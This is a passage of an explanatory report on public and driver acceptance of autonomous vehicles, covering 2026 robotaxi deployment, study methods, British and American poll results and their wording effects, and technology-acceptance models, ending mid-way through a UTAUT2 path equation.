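# Public and driver acceptance of autonomous vehicles: trust, perceived safety and preference for roads with many of them

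## Autonomous vehicles, mixed traffic and the ways people are studied

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions. Psychologists, traffic engineers and polling organisations study whether people would ride in AVs, whether they feel safe walking or driving near them, and whether they want them on the roads at all. A favourable attitude is usually called acceptance, which can mean being willing to use an AV or being willing to have other people's AVs on the road. Someone can easily hold one view without the other, so careful researchers measure the two separately.

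Few people who answer questions about autonomous vehicles have ridden in one. In February 2026, only 5% of American adults had ever ridden in a driverless car, according to Bishop's (2026) analysis for the Pew Research Center, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*.

### What counts as autonomous

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both, while the driver watches the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a slow motorway queue, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within its approved area and conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop when something fails, so it needs no one ready to take over.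 A Level 5 vehicle would do the same anywhere a human could drive.

Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles differ in whether the user may have to take back control. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on Levels 4 and 5 because those systems never need to hand control back, and includes Level 3 cars only while the automation is driving. That makes sense from the viewpoint of other drivers, who encounter a car under automated control either way. For the person inside the car, the difference is large. A Level 3 user may look away from the road but cannot fall asleep, and may have only seconds to understand the traffic before steering through it. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi never has to take over and decides only whether to ride.

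Survey respondents may not distinguish between these levels. If one person hears "self-driving" and pictures a Level 2 car while another pictures an empty driver's seat, they are answering different questions.

### Where driverless cars run in late 2026

A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading American operator. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that by the end of October it was operating in 15 US cities and had listed 15 more as next. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone with the app on 14 October. Two weeks later the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five cities it already served. *Waymo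 adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) compares that to the whole area Tesla's Robotaxi service covers in Houston.

Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, a figure known from a recall of its entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company had aimed for 8,000 by the end of that year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited by Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. To reach the first target, Waymo would have had to nearly double its fleet in about six weeks.

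One of Waymo's recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals. Waymo's filing listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported that the state's ban came a few days before the recalls. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, and Rivers wrote that one of the two faults still had no remedy on 30 November. Several of the best-known simulator experiments on AVs in traffic take place on simulated motorways, but for now an American driver is unlikely to meet a Waymo car on a real one.

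The other very large operator is Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's third-quarter results, 杨 (2026) wrote that Apollo Go was present in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres during the quarter. The city count is not directly comparable with Waymo's 15 because it includes places where the cars are only on trial, such as London and Hong Kong, as well as places with a driverless commercial service, such as Dubai.

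Apollo Go also had the year's clearest case of a Level 4 stop going wrong. On the evening of 31 March, a cloud-system failure stopped a number of its cars in the middle of roads in Wuhan, leaving passengers stuck on main routes. One passenger said they pressed the emergency call button repeatedly and were cut off each time, then phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. The company suspended service across the city the next day. Cars returned to three districts in August, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

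### Mixed traffic and the AV share

In mixed traffic, AVs and human-driven vehicles share the road. A human-driven vehicle is any vehicle that a person drives, with or without driver assistance, so a Level 2 car counts as human-driven. The AV share, which many papers call the penetration rate, is the percentage of vehicles on a road that are AVs. An AV-dense road is a road where most vehicles are AVs.

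The share of AVs in traffic can greatly change what a driver sees. If AVs and human-driven vehicles mix at random, a driver has an AV directly ahead one time in five at an AV share of 20%, and four times in five at 80%. The chance of having AVs both directly ahead and directly behind rises from 4% to 64%.

In no city is one vehicle in five in everyday traffic an AV. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cited Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each city: more than 1,200 cars over some 860 square kilometres in San Francisco, more than 900 over about 310 in Los Angeles, and more than 500 over about 900 in Phoenix. With every car out at once, that is roughly three AVs per square kilometre in Los Angeles and one for every two square kilometres in Phoenix. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, and fewer than two in every hundred thousand are Waymo's.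 Robotaxis spend more of the day moving than private cars do, so their share of traffic on the streets they serve is higher than registrations suggest, but still far below one vehicle in five.

Anyone who wants to know how drivers feel on a road with many autonomous vehicles has to recreate one on a test track or in a simulation, or ask people to imagine it.

### Five ways of meeting an AV

A passenger gives up control in return for a ride and can decline the next one, but a prospective owner has to consider the price, repairs, insurance and whether the car will work on the roads where they live. People buy Level 3 cars, whereas most people will only ever use a robotaxi by hailing one.

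Pedestrians and cyclists do not get a ride from the AV and have no say in whether it is there. They have no bodywork to protect them, and they need to know whether the vehicle has detected them and will give way, but there is no driver's face to check. Drivers of other cars are better protected and have more ways to respond, such as leaving a longer gap, overtaking, or cutting in on the assumption that the AV will brake. They may also fail to notice that the car ahead is an AV, in which case they react only to how it moves.

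Citizens judge whether and where the law should allow AVs, even if they never encounter one, and must weigh other people's risk as well as their own. When California's motor vehicle department took Waymo off the freeways, its spokesman cited the danger to construction workers in closed lanes, who were not customers and not necessarily drivers.

One person can occupy all five roles in a week and give a different answer in each. The role in which people answer depends on the question, as Pew's surveys show. In February 2026, as Bishop described, Pew asked people as passengers how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. In 2021 it had asked people as citizens whether widespread use of driverless cars would be good or bad for society. People could become less comfortable riding in driverless cars without coming to think them worse for society.

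### Four kinds of study

An opinion poll puts fixed questions to a sample chosen to represent a whole population. Pew's February poll had 5,119 respondents from a standing panel. Polls collect many answers quickly, and researchers can compare them across years and countries. Academic questionnaires work in much the same way, though often with volunteers who do not represent the population. In *Empirical Research for Mixed Traffic Research*, He, Zhou and colleagues cite two on acceptance, one with 647 Chinese drivers and one with 451 valid responses. They object that respondents who have never seen an AV answer from very limited knowledge, and that no questionnaire can capture how people steer, brake or cross. When they wrote, fully driverless cars were not yet, in their view, a commercial product. That has changed, but 95% of American adults have not ridden in one or are unsure whether they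 have, so the objection about limited knowledge still largely holds.

In interview studies, researchers talk at length with a few people, often a few dozen at most, and ask open questions, so participants can raise worries that a questionnaire might have left out. Interviews are useful for finding out what people mean when they say they do not trust a self-driving car, but not for estimating how many people feel that way.

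In a driving-simulator experiment, participants drive through a computer-generated traffic scene while the software records speed, gaps, braking and lane changes, and they usually fill in a questionnaire afterwards. Researchers call this a human-in-the-loop study because a real person acts inside the simulated scene. Some participants act as pedestrians or cyclists. In one experiment described by He and colleagues, 32 pairs, each a driver and a pedestrian, met at an unmarked crossing. Who went first depended more on how the two were moving than on personality traits such as sensation-seeking.

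Driving simulators let researchers show every participant the same scenes, in an order they choose, and set the share of autonomous vehicles in traffic to any level. Simulators range from a desktop screen with a game-style wheel to a partial car cabin on a platform that moves in six directions, with a view of more than 180 degrees. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and people may take risks there that they would not take on a real road.

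Field studies use real vehicles. Some researchers, including He and colleagues, use the term only for studies on closed tracks, where there is no public traffic and an experimenter rides along, but others also use it for studies on public roads. On-road studies put an instrumented car into ordinary traffic, which is more realistic but gives researchers far less control. In naturalistic studies, people drive for months in cars fitted with sensors, with no experimenter aboard. The largest, the American SHRP2 project, gathered about 3,700 participant-years of driving from nearly 2,360 people. Such data show how people drive day to day, but very little about how they respond to AVs, because AVs are rare and the sensors mostly monitor the participant's own car.

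Observational studies can use the AV's own sensors to record the traffic around it. One portion of the Waymo Open Dataset holds 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, 574 hours in all, of objects moving around the company's cars. Researchers can measure how closely a human driver followed the AV, but they cannot ask whether the driver felt safe or knew the car was an AV.

When a real AV is unavailable, researchers sometimes run a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden or disguised human drives while participants believe that the car is driving itself. The deception can fail. In one study that He and colleagues describe, 4 of the 12 participants thought a human was operating the system, and participants trusted the human driver more.

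### Reading the results

Many of these experiments use a within-participants design, in which each person tries every condition, for example one drive with few AVs around and another with many. If each condition instead goes to a different group, differences between people in nervousness, skill and liking for technology can hide the effect of the traffic. Comparing each person's own scores across conditions removes much of that variation. If people's scores in two conditions correlate at 0.75, a within-participants study needs about an eighth as many people as a separate-groups study of the same precision.

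When each participant drives in both conditions, they may drive better the second time from practice, or like the drive less because they are tired, so researchers usually have half the participants take the conditions in reverse order. Reversing the order does not prevent demand effects, which are shifts in answers because participants can tell what the researchers expect. A person who has just driven through two kinds of traffic can often guess what the study is about.

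A 95% confidence interval shows how far a result could be off because the study reached only some of the people it might have. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Pew's 5% of 5,119 people has an interval of roughly 4.4% to 5.6% if one treats the panel as a simple random sample, and a slightly wider one after accounting for the survey's weighting. For the 4 people in 12 (33%) who doubted the fake AV, the interval runs from about 10% to 65%. Neither interval accounts for a badly worded question or an unrepresentative sample.

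A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Suppose 12 people try two kinds of traffic and each names a favourite. If everyone chose by coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time, so a 10 to 2 result counts as significant. A 9 to 3 result does not, because a split at least that lopsided would occur about 15% of the time.

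We can infer little from the one-vote difference between those results, and a non-significant result from 12 people is not evidence that the two kinds of traffic feel the same. In a sample the size of Pew's, with thousands of respondents, even a weak preference such as a 51.5% to 48.5% split would be statistically significant. A team that tests 20 separate measures should expect about one significant result even if the traffic made no difference to any of them.

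## How many people accept autonomous vehicles, and the reasons they give

In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults in Britain whether fully driverless cars "should or should not be allowed on British roads". Twenty per cent said they should, 62% said they should not and 18% did not know. It then asked how willing people would be to ride in one as a passenger if the law allowed it. Seven per cent were very willing, 16% fairly willing, 25% fairly unwilling and 43% very unwilling, and 9% did not know.

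### Comfort, willingness and permission

News reports tend to group both answers under acceptance, along with answers to a third kind of question, about how comfortable people expect to feel in the vehicle. Comfort is different from willingness, which researchers call intention to use. A nervous flyer, for example, may still fly several times a year.

Excluding people who did not know, 25% in the British poll would ride in an autonomous vehicle and 24% would allow them. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners, conducted between 12 and 19 June. Asked about robotaxis in the city, 29% supported them, 42% opposed them, 23% neither supported nor opposed them and 6% did not know. Likewise, 29% said they were likely to use one, but 61% said they were unlikely to. So at least 19% were unlikely to use robotaxis but did not oppose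 them.

Londoners may be keener on driverless cars than Britons in general, but London's 29% and Britain's 20% are not directly comparable because the questions differed. The London question began with the words "in principle", described a taxi service rather than driverless cars in general, and offered a middle answer, which the British one lacked. Nearly a quarter of Londoners took the middle answer, and some of them would presumably have said no if they had had to choose.

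### How the figure moves with the question

Pollsters asked the British public about autonomous vehicles in many ways between October 2025 and March 2026. YouGov polled 1,000 adults about driverless taxis on 14 October. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) reports on the company's survey of 2,050 UK adults from 18 to 20 March, conducted for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport. Across these polls and the two January questions, between 6% and 34% of respondents answered favourably.

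| Question | Pollster and date | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or driverless taxi, at the same price and convenience | YouGov, October 2025 | 6% | 85% |
| Human or driverless taxi, which do you prefer | Opinium, March 2026 | 8% | 71% |
| Trust in a driverless taxi, a great deal or a fair amount | YouGov, October 2025 | 17% | 79% |
| Should the law allow driverless cars | YouGov, January 2026 | 20% | 62% |
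| Willing to be a passenger | YouGov, January 2026 | 23% | 68% |
| Likely to use one to get home after a night out | Opinium, March 2026 | 29% | not published |
| Comfortable riding in one, in good weather or in any weather | YouGov, October 2025 | 34% | 59% |

Both opponents and operators of robotaxis can find support in these polls, the opponents in the top line and the operators in the bottom one. Public opinion probably did not change much in those five months, but the questions lead people to picture different things.

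Most people prefer a human driver when asked to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a driver. We can infer little from this about what they would do if the driverless car were cheaper or ten minutes nearer, which is the choice passengers face where robotaxis run. Acceptance is higher when the question names a journey. Opinium found 28% acceptance for trips to medical appointments and 28% for trips to the airport, close to its figure for the night out, although only 8% of the same sample preferred a driverless taxi when no journey was named. Acceptance also rises when the question specifies good conditions. In the October poll, only 12% were comfortable in any weather, and another 22% were comfortable as long as the weather was good. Neiss likewise reported that American adults were most comfortable on roads with low speed limits and least comfortable in snow or ice, based on a DHM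 Research survey of 666 people in April 2026.

Answers also depend on who would ride, whether the question mentions riding, and what response options people have. In a US survey that Insurance Journal (2019) reported, only 19% were comfortable with the idea of putting family members in a fully self-driving car. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 American citizens, 32% were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, a question that doesn't mention riding in one. In an older poll across 17 markets, YouGov asked people to agree or disagree that self-driving vehicles made them nervous. The share who agreed, 43%, is low for this literature, but 27% chose the middle option and only 24% disagreed.

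Even for a single survey question, the acceptance rate depends on which answers are added together. Pew's February 2026 poll is the usual source for the claim that most Americans reject driverless cars. According to Bishop, 7% of adults in that poll would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable. That 71% includes the 43% of all adults who would be not at all comfortable. A headline could therefore report that seven in ten Americans are uncomfortable, or that fewer than half rule out feeling any comfort. The 16% who would be somewhat comfortable are hard to classify, because they could count as accepting when a robotaxi is the only car available and as refusing otherwise.

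### Britain, the United States and elsewhere

YouGov asked the same questions about driverless taxis in the United States and Britain, which few pollsters have done. It surveyed 1,002 American adults in August 2025 and the British about six weeks later. In the United States, 53% would not be comfortable in one under any circumstances, compared with 59% in Britain, and 78% would choose a human driver, compared with 85%. Americans appear slightly more open to driverless taxis, as gaps of six and seven points are a little larger than chance would usually produce with samples of about a thousand.

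YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) found the British the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Several years earlier, when crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system were all over the news, YouGov had also found 73% of Britons uncomfortable as passengers. The two surveys probably used different methods, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives little sign that Britons are becoming more accepting.

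The widest comparison comes from the International Social Survey Programme, a network of research institutes that put the same questions to national samples. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses answers from roughly 42,000 adults in 29 countries, not including Britain. Respondents answered "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, 57% chose 0 to 3, which the paper counts as uncomfortable. That share was above average in the United States. The Japanese and South Koreans were consistently more at ease, and concern was highest in the Philippines.

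Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in people's answers to their three questions (the other two were on robotic surgery and jobs lost to AI). You therefore can't predict someone's view well from their nationality, because people within each country disagree so much. Countries can still differ widely on average. On the jobs question, the share of people who were worried ranged from roughly 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. Some of the differences between countries may be due to timing, since the fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, with the American interviews in 2024.

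Few Los Angeles County residents consider AVs safe, although Waymo runs one of its largest fleets there. *LABarometer*, a University of Southern California (USC) survey, questioned 1,280 residents between 20 February and 10 May 2026. According to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), 5% had used an autonomous ride-hailing service in the previous year, compared with 28% for services such as Uber and Lyft. Only 9% rated AVs safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. The USC researchers said they could not tell whether residents distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers in Los Angeles would react to it.

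### AAA's yearly question about fear

AAA, the federation of American motoring clubs, has the longest series of surveys on riding in self-driving vehicles. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Finds Americans Afraid of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) reported that three in four drivers were afraid to ride in one. By late 2017 the share had fallen to 63%, and Korosec's *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (2018) reported AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers than a year before would trust a self-driving car to drive them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in May Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that the share of drivers who were afraid had risen to 73%.

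AAA found that 55% of drivers were afraid of autonomous vehicles in 2022 and 68% in 2023. The share then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in January 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). AAA appears not to have published a figure for 2026.

These numbers show a single trend only if AAA kept asking the same question. Reports of the 2016 survey describe a "self-driving car", while those of the spring 2018 survey describe a "fully self-driving vehicle", a stricter description that may have frightened more people. The latest waves are easier to compare. CBT News and The Georgia Virtue, for 2023 and 2024, and Puma (2025), in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, for 2025, all describe a mid-January survey of a panel that AAA chose to represent American households. The 2025 wave had 888 drivers and a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the earlier waves were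 about as large, a change between two waves must exceed roughly six points to be unlikely to result from chance. The seven-point fall from 2023 to 2025 is just large enough, but the five-point fall from 2024 to 2025 is not.

In AAA's 2025 survey, 61% of respondents were afraid of the vehicles, 13% would trust them and 26% were unsure, according to InsideEVs. Kelley Blue Book put trust at 15% in 2022 and 9% in 2024. Between 2022 and 2025, fear rose by six points while trust fell by two, so most of the net increase in fear must have come from people who had been unsure.

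Puma reports that 53% of drivers in the 2025 wave would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, while 61% were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) surveyed around 2,000 drivers a year, with unchanged wording. Respondents first watched a video on the levels of automation, and the analysis left out anyone who still reported little or no understanding of them. Over the six years, drivers came to trust Level 2 more and Levels 4 and 5 less. Their comfort with the idea of a Level 5 taxi, bus or private car fell, and rose only for Level 5 trains and subways.

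The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published the preferences of 316 drivers from a standing panel who answered at both the start and the end of the period. They were asked which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. Many moved toward the middle levels, which means little on its own, since anyone who starts at Level 0 or Level 5 can move in only one direction. But the number who preferred Level 4 or 5 fell from 107 to 80, as 54 people left those levels and 27 joined them, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The 316 drivers do not represent the country, and they were about five years older by the end, but as a group the same people lost interest in full automation over a period in which robotaxis went from a curiosity to a business.

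The foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes may have shaped opinion. That is plausible, but it did not ask people what they had read or seen. Lack of knowledge does not look like the main obstacle to acceptance. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026) describes a confidence index by the research firm J.D. Power and a consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, but the index stayed at 39 out of 100.

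The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026) describes a new survey that is due to run until mid-2027 and could become a regular one. The survey may replace automation-level definitions that the foundation considers dated.

### Reasons other than crashes

Fear of crashes tops nearly every list of reasons people give for rejecting autonomous vehicles. But when researchers for the *Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report* surveyed 2,081 Americans in March 2026, 53% were unwilling to use robotaxis, and 42% were still unwilling when asked to suppose that the cars were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Assuming perfect safety therefore removed only about a fifth of the refusals. Some respondents probably didn't accept that assumption and answered as if the cars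 were merely safer, so the 42% figure overstates how much resistance is unrelated to safety. Their disbelief is unlikely to explain all the remaining refusals, though.

The other reasons are harder to rank, because respondents can choose only from the reasons a pollster lists, and the results also depend on how the question is asked. The AAA Foundation had drivers rate each concern separately, and 61% were extremely or very concerned about data privacy in a Level 5 vehicle. The Greater London Authority asked Londoners to pick up to three main concerns from a list, and 7% picked privacy. Americans may care more about privacy than Londoners do, but the difference in method surely explains part of the gap. Only 17% of Londoners trusted the companies with their data a great deal or a fair amount, and 39% did not trust them at all. Londoners seem to dislike handing over their data but worry more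 about other aspects of robotaxis.

Londoners' most common concerns were how the vehicle would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), road danger (41%) and system failure (39%). The absence of a human driver and the newness of the technology each concerned 28%, and job losses, including among taxi drivers, concerned 25%. Fewer were concerned about hacking (13%), cost (12%) or extra congestion (6%).

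Job losses ranked far higher in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026), which reported in November that they were what the British feared most. The wording of the question could explain some of the difference, since asking what driverless cars would do to the country may bring taxi drivers to mind more readily than asking what worries people about the vehicles. GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* lists the main objections of British people opposed to the technology as safety (nearly a quarter), technical failure (18%), lack of human control (17%), hacking (12%), insurance and liability (11%), ethical dilemmas in emergencies (10%) and cost (8%). These add up to about 100%, which leaves no room for jobs. The list is one of the few to include liability, so the 11% is about the only measure here of how many people mind not knowing who pays after a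 crash.

Loss of control covers at least two worries. In a Consumer Intelligence survey of more than 1,000 UK drivers, 73% said they would trust their own judgement over the car's systems, according to Huseyin (2025), in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*. That objection makes sense for a car one would otherwise drive, but it cannot explain why 85% of Britons would pick a human taxi driver, since a taxi passenger has no control in either case. Passengers would miss having another person in the car who can deal with trouble. Similarly, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reported in November 2026 that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. However, trains also differ from cars in that they run on rails and don't have other vehicles cutting in front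 of them.

Some passengers see the absence of a driver as an advantage. In the Los Angeles survey, 23% rated driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft with drivers. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. These ratings are low for both types of service.

There is little evidence for the popular explanation that people reject AVs because they enjoy driving. YouGov's *Transportation* (2026) surveyed 2,149 American citizens in late August and early September and found that 41% considered driving a car very enjoyable and 39% somewhat enjoyable, well ahead of trains and buses. But the survey did not ask about AVs. Someone who loves driving may resent a car without a steering wheel and still be happy to take a robotaxi home from a bar. Enjoyment of driving should matter most when people decide what to buy, but price matters then too. In the AAA Foundation's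 2025 wave, 72% of drivers were extremely or very concerned about what a Level 5 car would cost.

Distrust of companies goes beyond data. Ardary (2026), reporting a Texas poll in June, wrote that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles and want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the firms that run them. A yes-or-no question can miss such conditions. Opinium asked Britons whether the country should keep its roads closed to driverless vehicles run by firms from outside the UK and its allies, and 41% agreed, 24% disagreed and 35% were unsure.

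Among Opinium's respondents, 33% said that driverless cars had no benefits, the most common answer, while 31% mentioned fewer drunk or dangerous drivers and 21% better transport for disabled people. People who expect no benefit have no reason to accept even a small risk, which may partly explain why the promise of perfect safety persuades so few people.

### Age, sex, income and city

Age divides opinion more than any other characteristic that pollsters routinely record. In Opinium's poll, half of those aged 65 and over saw no benefits, against 18% of those under 35. The same poll found that 42% of under-35s would be likely to take a driverless car home after a night out, against 29% of all adults. Consumer Intelligence found that 46% of UK drivers over 65 would "definitely not" ride in a self-driving car, compared with 16% of those aged 25 to 34. Younger people are more open than older people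 but still not keen. Puma notes that most younger American drivers would not ride in a robotaxi either, and Bishop reports that few adults in any age group would feel comfortable. In London, people aged 35 to 49 were the most supportive, rather than the youngest.

Men are usually more willing than women to accept autonomous vehicles. The Greater London Authority found that men were more likely to support robotaxis, expect to use them and trust the companies with their data, while women more often named road danger as a concern. In the AAA Foundation's surveys, women preferred automation Levels 1 to 3 more often than men did, and Levels 4 and 5 less often. The harassment figures from Los Angeles complicate that pattern, because a woman may think the car is more likely to crash and still feel safer in it late at night.

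Higher income and education are weakly associated with greater acceptance. Gizmodo reported that Americans with higher incomes seemed more open to the technology in a Gallup survey, and the AAA Foundation's data showed that drivers with a bachelor's degree were more likely to prefer high levels of automation. However, Pew found discomfort across all income groups. Londoners in professional and clerical households were more supportive of robotaxis than others, but no more likely to say they would use one.

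Acceptance also varies by place, and operators like this comparison best because it implies that people come to accept the cars once they arrive. Kothari reported in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (January 2026) that acceptance was higher in cities where Waymo runs than where it does not. In Opinium's poll, the share of people who would probably take a driverless car home at the end of an evening was 42% in the West Midlands, 37% in London and 18% in the North East. Opinium suggested that the West Midlands' history as a test area may have helped. These comparisons are less reliable than they look. The North East has about 4% of the UK's people, so a sample of 2,050 includes only about 80 of them, and the 18% could easily be 10% or 26%. Chance could explain the gap between the West Midlands and London, but the gap between the West Midlands and the North East is too large for that.

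Waymo also tends to choose cities with good weather and many people who like new technology, so residents may have been more willing to accept driverless cars before the service arrived. Bishop found that 40% of people who have ridden in a driverless car are very comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else. This comparison has the same problem, because people who were less afraid to begin with are more likely to try one.

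### What an opt-in panel can represent

YouGov and Opinium use opt-in panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for a small reward. Pew and AAA use probability panels, whose organisers pick households or telephone numbers at random and invite the people selected. The AAA Foundation's panel also supplies an internet connection or a device to households that lack one.

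Opt-in pollsters use weighting to correct for samples that don't match the population. If the share of people over 65 in the sample is half the national share, the pollster counts each of them twice. YouGov weighted its October poll by age, gender, education, region and social grade. Weighting by age works if the over-65s on the panel resemble those who are not on it. There is reason to doubt this for autonomous vehicles, because retired people who answer online polls are probably more comfortable with technology than those who avoid the internet. Weighting counts the first group twice without adding anyone from the second. If so, opt-in polls understate resistance to autonomous vehicles. Nobody can tell by how much from the poll itself, and the usual three-point margin of error does not cover this bias because it is calculated for a random sample.

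Polls also have trouble measuring rare experiences. Suppose 5% of people have ridden in an AV, and 3% of a panel answer at random to collect the reward. Half of the random answerers will say yes when asked whether they have ridden in one, so the poll will report over 6%. The extra people counted as riders have never ridden in an AV, and their answers will blur any comparison between riders and everyone else.

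Even carefully sampled surveys can disagree. In three American surveys in 2026, the share of people who had ridden in a driverless car was 5% (Pew), about 10% (Gallup) and about 7% (a February and March survey of 8,567 adults described by Batur and Pendyala of Arizona State University). Some respondents may have counted a ride in a Tesla with its driver-assistance system on. Surveys can differ by a factor of two on a factual question like this, so a difference of a few points in how people say they would feel is too small to support a conclusion.

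Opt-in polls are still useful. They are good for showing how an answer changes with the wording, since the same kind of people answer each version, and for following a trend if the company keeps its panel and question the same. They can also show large differences between groups. When 62% of a panel would forbid driverless cars and 20% would allow them, no believable error in the panel could turn that into a majority in favour. But finding out whether the true figure for opposition is 55% or 68% takes a random sample.

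## Models that explain who accepts the technology

Polls measure how many people would ride in an autonomous vehicle but reveal little about why. A Londoner who picks "road danger" from a list of concerns may also doubt that the service would be useful and have friends who laugh at the idea. To find out which of these matters most, researchers ask each person dozens of questions about the same vehicle and calculate which answers are associated with an intention to use it. They usually take the questions from a general theory of why people adopt new technology.

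### TAM and UTAUT2

In 1989 the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which is based on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks the technology would help them do what they want. Perceived ease of use is how little effort they think it would take. Both beliefs increase a person's intention to use the technology, and intention leads to use. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, because people get more out of a tool that is easy to use.

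Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged TAM with seven other models in 2003, under the name Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. The 2012 version for consumers, UTAUT2, has seven predictors of intention:

- Performance expectancy: how useful people expect the technology to be (much the same as TAM's perceived usefulness).
- Effort expectancy: how easy they expect it to be to use.
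- Social influence: whether people who matter to them would want them to use it.
- Facilitating conditions: whether they would have the knowledge, help and equipment they need.
- Hedonic motivation: how much they would enjoy it.
- Price value: whether the benefits would be worth the money.
- Habit: how far past use has made it routine.

Studies of AVs have mostly left out price value and habit, since people could not form a habit of using a car that was not yet on sale.

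Neither theory covers danger. An office worker may find a spreadsheet useless or confusing but does not expect it to injure anyone, so AV researchers added perceived risk and trust (the expectation that the vehicle will do what a person needs when that person could be harmed). *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which trust formed before any experience of the car influenced attitudes to Level 3 vehicles more than usefulness did. It also reviews a study of Hong Kong drivers in which a model that included trust, system quality and compatibility explained 68% of the variance in intention scores.

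The same review objects that all these additions still concern the technology, namely whether it is trustworthy, enjoyable or effective. People might also come to favour automated driving because they think the human drivers around them are getting worse, and neither TAM nor UTAUT2 accounts for this.

### From questionnaire items to path coefficients

Most of this research uses structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates attitudes from groups of related answers and how strongly those attitudes are linked. *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance* (Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues, 2020) applied it to survey answers from 9,118 car drivers in eight European countries. The drivers read a description of a Level 3 car, called a "conditionally automated car" in the questionnaire, and rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The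 survey was part of L3Pilot, an EU-funded project that tested such cars on public roads.

Two of the statements were "Using a conditionally automated car would be fun" and "Using a conditionally automated car would be enjoyable". The method assumes that one underlying attitude, enjoyment, produces both answers. Researchers call enjoyment a latent variable because they cannot observe it directly. Each statement gets a loading, which is the correlation between the answer and the latent variable. The loadings were 0.78 for "fun" and 0.86 for "enjoyable". Squaring them shows that enjoyment accounts for 61% of the variation in the first answer and 74% in the second. The remaining variation is noise or comes from something other than enjoyment. Multiplying the two loadings gives 0.67, the correlation that the model predicts between the two answers.

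The researchers built the other latent variables in the same way. For usefulness they used statements that the car would help people reach their destination more safely and more comfortably. For intention they used "I intend to use a conditionally automated car in the future" and "I plan to buy a conditionally automated car once it is available". They then estimated how well the other latent variables predict intention:

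intention = 0.496 × enjoyment + 0.393 × social influence + 0.107 × usefulness + a remainder

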